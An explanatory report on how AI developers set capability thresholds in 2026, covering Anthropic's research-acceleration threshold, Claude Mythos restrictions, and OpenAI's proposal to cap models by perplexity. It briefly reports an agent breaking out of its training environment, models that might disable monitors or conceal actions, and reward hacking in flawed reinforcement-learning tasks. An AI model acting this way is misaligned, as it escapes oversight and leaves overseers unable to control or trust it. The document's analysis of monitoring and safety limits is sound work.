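Replacement thresholds don't distinguish among models that match or exceed the experts. A model that can do one specialist's work is over Anthropic's higher weapons threshold, and so is a model that can do what all the specialists together could not. The top level of Morris and colleagues' percentile scale has the same problem. Anthropic's wording also fits the stronger model awkwardly, because a team would not "otherwise" have recruited a specialist to design a weapon that no specialist could design. Anthropic would surely count such a model anyway, but the definition covers it only if readers take "substitute for" to include "exceed".

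Human ability doesn't cap the pace of research, which can rise to five or fifty times the old rate. But the pace measures the whole company's output rather than one model's ability. A model that surpassed every researcher might not double the pace if its experiments had to wait for chips, while thousands of copies of a merely competent model might. So although TasteVal found that one model chose experiments more efficiently than recruited experts, tests like it can't show whether progress has doubled.

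OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold also remains meaningful when models surpass people, but the systems being attacked change. Suppose a model breaks into 60 of 100 well-defended systems. A year later, the owners have used similar models to repair most of the flaws, and the same model gets into only ten. Its ability hasn't changed, yet it might no longer meet the threshold. Evaluators could test models on copies of the original systems to measure how models improve, and on current systems to measure the present danger.

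### A baseline that moves

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't becomes harder once nearly everyone uses it. If each new model makes its users 20% more effective than the previous one did, then after four releases users are slightly more than twice as effective as they were at the start. A company that compared each model only with its predecessor would see only the 20% gains and never notice that it had passed a twofold threshold.

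OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this by naming a past year, but the choice of year affects the result. Suppose a team has a 5% chance of completing a project with the tools of 2021, 10% with the AI models of 2023 and 30% with a new model. The new model makes the team six times as likely to succeed as it was with the 2021 tools, but only three times as likely as with the 2023 models.

The conditions of a fixed year are also difficult to recreate. Researchers can forbid a control group to use AI, but they can't restore habits that people have lost, and ordinary search engines now provide AI-written answers. Working time has become harder to measure too. In February 2026, METR noted that many software developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, so the time each task takes is a less reliable measure of their productivity.

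AI's effect on research speed is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe how fast AI would have progressed without AI. For its threshold to be met, Anthropic requires the pace of progress to be double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. In July 2026, it clarified how this applies when something else slows research. If a chip shortage would have halved the pace but AI tools exactly made up the loss, AI would be doubling the pace relative to what it would have been, but the threshold wouldn't be met because progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect the start of self-reinforcing progress, and a steady pace is weak evidence of that.

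A moving baseline still helps show how much one release adds to the danger. If criminals can already get equally good help from a rival's model, withholding a new one may prevent few attacks. But the total danger could be high even if each company can truthfully claim that its model adds little. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes Anthropic's assessment of both the added and the total danger.

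### Whether Anthropic had crossed its research threshold

In autumn 2026, the evidence on Anthropic's research threshold was so close to the line that assessments of it differed within a few days.

| Published | Assessment |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report: leading indicators suggest an acceleration of less than two |
| November 5 | METR: plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15 |
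| November 6 | Cotra: the threshold appears to have been crossed |
| November 9 | Anthropic on Claude Mythos 5.2: this model has not met the threshold, though this is uncertain |
| November 10 | Anthropic's share prospectus: the threshold has been met |

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the risk report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed at that time.

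The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to matter for safety, and probably too small to measure. With a 15% margin of error, the true value could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 2.3. Cotra relies on METR's finding that progress at Anthropic from October 2025 to October 2026 was about twice as fast as in the previous twelve months. Anthropic's threshold uses a different baseline, the fastest extended progress without much help from AI, so the two figures don't have to agree.

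Anthropic's statements of November 9 and 10 are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's overall pace. Its policy lets it count a doubling that it "observes or expects", and the prospectus bases the decision on future models. This allows the company to act before the evidence is complete. Benchmark scores show that progress has sped up only after the research behind them is finished.

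Outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

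The consequences of crossing the threshold have also changed. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model that had passed a threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place. Version 3, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and doesn't commit the company to following the recommendations unless other developers do too. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

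Anthropic's own plans at the research threshold include logging all critical AI development work, using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and ambitious security research. It also promises an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold. That definition is hard to apply now, because Anthropic has declared the threshold met without naming a model that meets it.

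### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable

Anthropic's most prominent decision to restrict a model in 2026 concerned cyber operations, for which its policy has no threshold. In April, the company limited its new Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. The organisations used it to secure their software in a programme called Project Glasswing.

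The policy's list of changes shows no cyber threshold added or removed since the February rewrite, so the version in force that April presumably had none either. However, Anthropic had clarified on April 2 that it could take measures such as pausing development even when the policy didn't require them. The restriction therefore seems to have been based on the company's general judgement rather than a written threshold.

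The reasons given for it were closest to a threshold based on effects. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as able to identify severe software vulnerabilities automatically. Calling the model a "leap" also compares it with earlier ones. In August, Anthropic described a newer internal model as a noticeable improvement but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview. A smaller leap is a poor reason to relax controls, because a small improvement on a dangerous model still produces a slightly more dangerous one.

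In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The first of OpenAI's two routes to Critical requires a model to both find unknown flaws and build attacks on them. A model that was good only at building attacks would not qualify by that route, but it could still be dangerous, because many organisations take months to repair publicly known flaws.

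Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use on June 9. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. The company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states explicitly that both names refer to the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

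Fable and Mythos differ in who may use the underlying model and which requests it will answer. A threshold applied to that model would give the same result for both products, even though the danger they pose is different. Someone who wanted to use the model to attack a hospital would first have to get past Fable's safeguards or gain access to Mythos.

These conditions of use resemble the permissions and task classes in an AI agent's operational design domain (ODD), and task classes are again harder to enforce. A security engineer and a burglar might both ask a model to find the weak point in some software. Safeguards that block the request make Fable less useful to the engineer, but allowing it helps the burglar. Giving the engineer's employer access to Mythos solves this only as long as the employer keeps its account secure.

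Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic still leaves cyber operations out of the main dangers it assesses. He understands the argument that a cyberattack may not be catastrophic enough on its own, but thinks the company has to address cyber operations in practice. OpenAI gives a further reason to include them: a model that could break out of its test environment or disable its monitors could prevent the company from tracking any other risk.

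### Thresholds based on ability or on harm

The best argument for comparing models with people is that it can show whether a model removes a known obstacle to harm. If few groups can develop new biological weapons because only a few hundred people know how, a model that can replace those people removes that obstacle. A company can recognise this without estimating how many groups would try or how many people would die. It can also test abilities safely, unlike catastrophes, by running trials with novices and experts on harmless tasks.

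But the comparison is informative only if lack of expertise is what holds people back. If the main obstacle is obtaining materials, even a model that surpasses every specialist may add little danger. A model that is worse than the specialists could still add a great deal if people mostly give up because the work is tedious, since tedium doesn't stop it.

A threshold based on harm addresses these points because it takes account of every obstacle and safeguard, and it applies equally well to abilities that no human has. Google DeepMind's references to additional expected harm are a step toward such a threshold. OpenAI uses harm to choose which abilities to track, but its thresholds still describe abilities. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people would die or be gravely injured, or if the economic damage would reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

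The objection is that nobody can estimate such harm well. Suppose a company expects ten groups a year to attempt an attack with its model. It gives each group a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding because of the model, and estimates that a successful attack would kill a million people. The expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year. If each of the three estimates could be three times too high or too low, the true number of deaths could be from 37 to 27,000 a year.

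There is no record of AI-assisted catastrophes comparable to the real landings against which aircraft engineers can check their simulations, and attackers change their behaviour in response to safeguards. This may be why Anthropic expresses risk in words. In August it raised its rating of the risk that models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media. These ratings don't show how large the increase was.

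A company also has a stake in the estimate, and a range this wide lets it choose a convenient figure. The results of a trial in which novices complete a laboratory task are harder to adjust afterward. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and would prefer that third parties decide which developers' arguments are adequate.

Companies can use the two approaches at different stages. A capability threshold can determine when a company must stop and analyse the danger, and the estimated harm can then help determine who gets access and with which safeguards. The threshold should be low enough to leave time for the analysis, so setting it near human ability is reasonable even if models will far exceed that level.

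One of Anthropic's thresholds already depends on use as well as ability. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately capable of acting on their own and concealing it. A model can therefore cross this threshold without new training when a company gives it access to the systems that train and test its successor.

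## The 2026 proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human ability

AI developers set their own capability thresholds, many of them close to human ability. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all the leading companies share limits set above human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that people's control over the future is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

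The short commentary *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes the proposal's two principles: there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes compared with people, and companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

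Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Constantin reports that in September OpenAI suspended work on its strongest models after an agent broke out of its training environment. Altman and Brockman say the suspension put the company at a competitive disadvantage.

### What the proposal leaves open

| Question | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Who sets the limits? | AI companies, by agreement, but society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed people |
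| Where is the first limit? | Not stated |
| What is the measure? | Perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text |
| Who checks the companies? | Not stated |
| What happens if a company breaks a limit? | Not stated |

Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is accurate for now, because the proposal gives no number for the limit and so no company can break it. A text meant to open negotiations can reasonably leave the number for later. Enforcement is harder to postpone, because a company gains most from breaking a limit when its rivals keep to it.

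### How perplexity works

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested the measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. He wants developers to compare their models by how well they predict, and to use the results in shared safety standards. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ".

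Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability of the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, whose exponential is 4. The model was therefore as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers often quote the average itself, here 1.39, and call it the log-perplexity or loss.

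Perplexity depends on the text. A model has a lower perplexity on a standard contract than on a poem, because the contract is easier to predict. The text also has to be new to the model, because a model that had memorised it would score close to 1. OpenAI measures perplexity on some of its internal code, which it keeps out of training.

Perplexity also depends on how software divides the text into tokens. Suppose a model gives the word "unbreakable" a probability of 1/8. If the word is a single token, the perplexity is 8. If the software splits it into "un", "break" and "able", and each piece gets a probability of 1/2, the word's probability is still 1/8 but the perplexity is 2. Researchers can avoid this by averaging over characters instead of tokens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's published figures may not account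 for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

### People predict text worse than GPT-2

Perplexity may allow a direct comparison between models and people, since people can also guess the next word. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) made that comparison and found that models had passed people years earlier.

In the first experiment, 60 people guessed passages from web pages one token at a time, seeing the right answer after each guess. The participants were staff and advisers of the researchers' laboratory and members of a Facebook group, and they earned $30 an hour. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right, while OpenAI's GPT-3 got 56% right on the same text. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which is more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, did better than every participant. Practice made little difference. Seven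 people guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, and their accuracy was between 26% and 32%.

Measuring human perplexity was harder, because nobody can state a probability for each of about 50,000 possible tokens. In the second experiment, 54 people saw a passage and two candidates for the next token, one real and one generated by the smallest version of GPT-2. They rated how likely each candidate was, choosing from 11 options between 1% and 99%.

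With enough of these comparisons, the researchers could calculate the probability a person implicitly gave the real token. If there were only two other candidates, and the person thought one was half as likely as the real token and the other a quarter as likely, the real token's probability would be 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or about 57%. With 50,000 candidates, the researchers had to estimate the sum from a small sample of likely ones. Measured this way, people had a higher perplexity than the smallest GPT-2 model.

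The size of the gap is uncertain because some participants found the scoring hard to understand, and people are bad at stating precise probabilities even when they know the language well. In the first experiment, the gap narrowed considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may have won partly because they store more general knowledge than people do.

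An earlier, widely cited estimate gave humans a perplexity of 12, better than GPT-3's 20.5. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the 12 to a study in which people rated how human sentences sounded. Its researchers had fitted a curve to the ratings for weak models and extended it far beyond them to get a "human" score.

People still wrote much more coherently than GPT-2. A writer needs only one good continuation, whereas a predictor has to estimate the probability of all the plausible ones, including rare names and odd spellings. GPT-2's time horizon was only two seconds, so a model can be superhuman at prediction while being able to do almost no useful work.

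### Where a limit would get its meaning

A human score would therefore be of little use on this scale, because models passed it before they could do much that people value. OpenAI's published points come from its own models. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the log-perplexities in the table, and the second column gives the converted values, assuming the logarithms are natural.

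| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative capabilities, which it expects |

Companies could agree on a limit of 0.70 without knowing how a person would score. But the number would indicate only that a model is about as uncertain of each token of OpenAI's code as it would be of a coin toss. To know what the limit prevents, companies would have to know what models with that score can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale.

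Equal steps on the scale may not be equal steps in ability either. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y**, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares loss with human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but doesn't change evenly with it.

The proposal's first principle concerns AI's ability relative to people, and the limits are supposed to loosen as people become more capable. Perplexity, the suggested measure, doesn't show how much to loosen them. The condition on monitoring is more useful, because evaluators can test whether people or their software notice when a model does something forbidden. If they catch 99% of planted violations at one level of loss and 80% at the next, companies have a reason to stop between the two, regardless of how a human would score.

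### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, answered Pachocki on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls the OpenAI essay a valuable contribution, says he is "eager to collaborate on shared measures for pacing" and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. According to the Chinese report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), the curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and is markedly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2.

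Outsiders can compare the slopes of the two companies' loss curves but not the loss values, because Anthropic also tests on its own code. A loss of 0.80 at one company could correspond to 0.70 or 0.90 at the other.

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. One is that it covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out any ability that a model gains later from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's internal index of overall capability:

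| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz sees the same pattern in OpenAI's pretraining scores, which barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

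Kaplan also objects that companies could game the measure, and that limiting only pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes the post's warning that this "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning can reward a model for cheating if the tasks are badly designed, as Anthropic found with its computer-use tasks. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

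These objections are strongest against a limit based on loss alone, which Pachocki didn't propose. By Kaplan's own summary, Pachocki's limits would use loss "and other measurements", and OpenAI acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning doesn't improve a model's perplexity. Kaplan wants companies to track three more things: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Adding the first and third would make the limits more informative but also easier to dispute, because both are hard to measure for the same reasons as METR's time horizons and Anthropic's research threshold.

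### How a company could raise its score

Developers normally want the lowest loss they can get. Under a limit, a company whose model is close to that limit would benefit from a higher loss, and raising the loss need not make the model weaker.

Suppose a company spreads a tenth of its model's probability evenly over all possible tokens. The probability of the right token falls by about 10%, so the loss rises by ln(1 ÷ 0.9), or about 0.105. A model with a loss of 0.76 would then have a loss of about 0.865, close to GPT-4.5's, and the company could undo the change at any time. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, gives a simpler example. A model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it has infinite perplexity because it gives zero probability to something that does occur.

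An inspector with access to the model would probably notice such crude tricks. A change in the mix of training data would be harder to challenge, because a company could have honest reasons for it. The inspector would also need a common test. An independent body could keep a secret text, run every company's pretrained models on it and average the loss over characters. The body would have to replace the text regularly in case it leaked into training data.

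### How much a loss limit would slow progress

Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. He used 19 open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured each model's loss before its later training and compared it with the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

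Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore about 52% as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. The result was similar for loss on code, web pages and other text.

Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for the leading companies' models, which it might not. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would move people and chips to the later stages, as Kaplan expects, and progress there could then speed up. Still, halving the pace would be a large effect for a limit on one number, and Ivanov suggests it might even be the right amount.

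### The case for a cheap measure

OpenAI has tracked loss since at least 2019, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, acknowledges that it has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Measuring loss requires no human participants, no judges and no new tasks when models improve. Researchers can also use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so a company could see that it was approaching a limit before finishing the model.

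A limit on loss also accounts for gains in training efficiency, which a limit on computing power would miss. 机器之心 reports that, according to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. If a company finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computing, it could train a much stronger model without exceeding a limit on computing, but it would still have to stay within the same limit on loss.

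Publishing the figures has already been useful. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's data on 13 models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may partly reflect how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits having little test text.

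The alternative, judging each model's safeguards, also has problems. Westover's (2026) criticism in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* applies to OpenAI's second principle, though he wasn't replying to OpenAI. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on contested judgements while companies pressed them to approve. A numerical limit leaves less room for that pressure once everyone has agreed on the test.

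In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlines legislation that would rely on more than a numerical limit. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and place independent evaluators inside companies. These evaluators could run the secret-text test with few resources and check whether a company had tampered with its model. They would still need a separate test after reinforcement learning, because a limit that stopped GPT-4.5 would have allowed o3.
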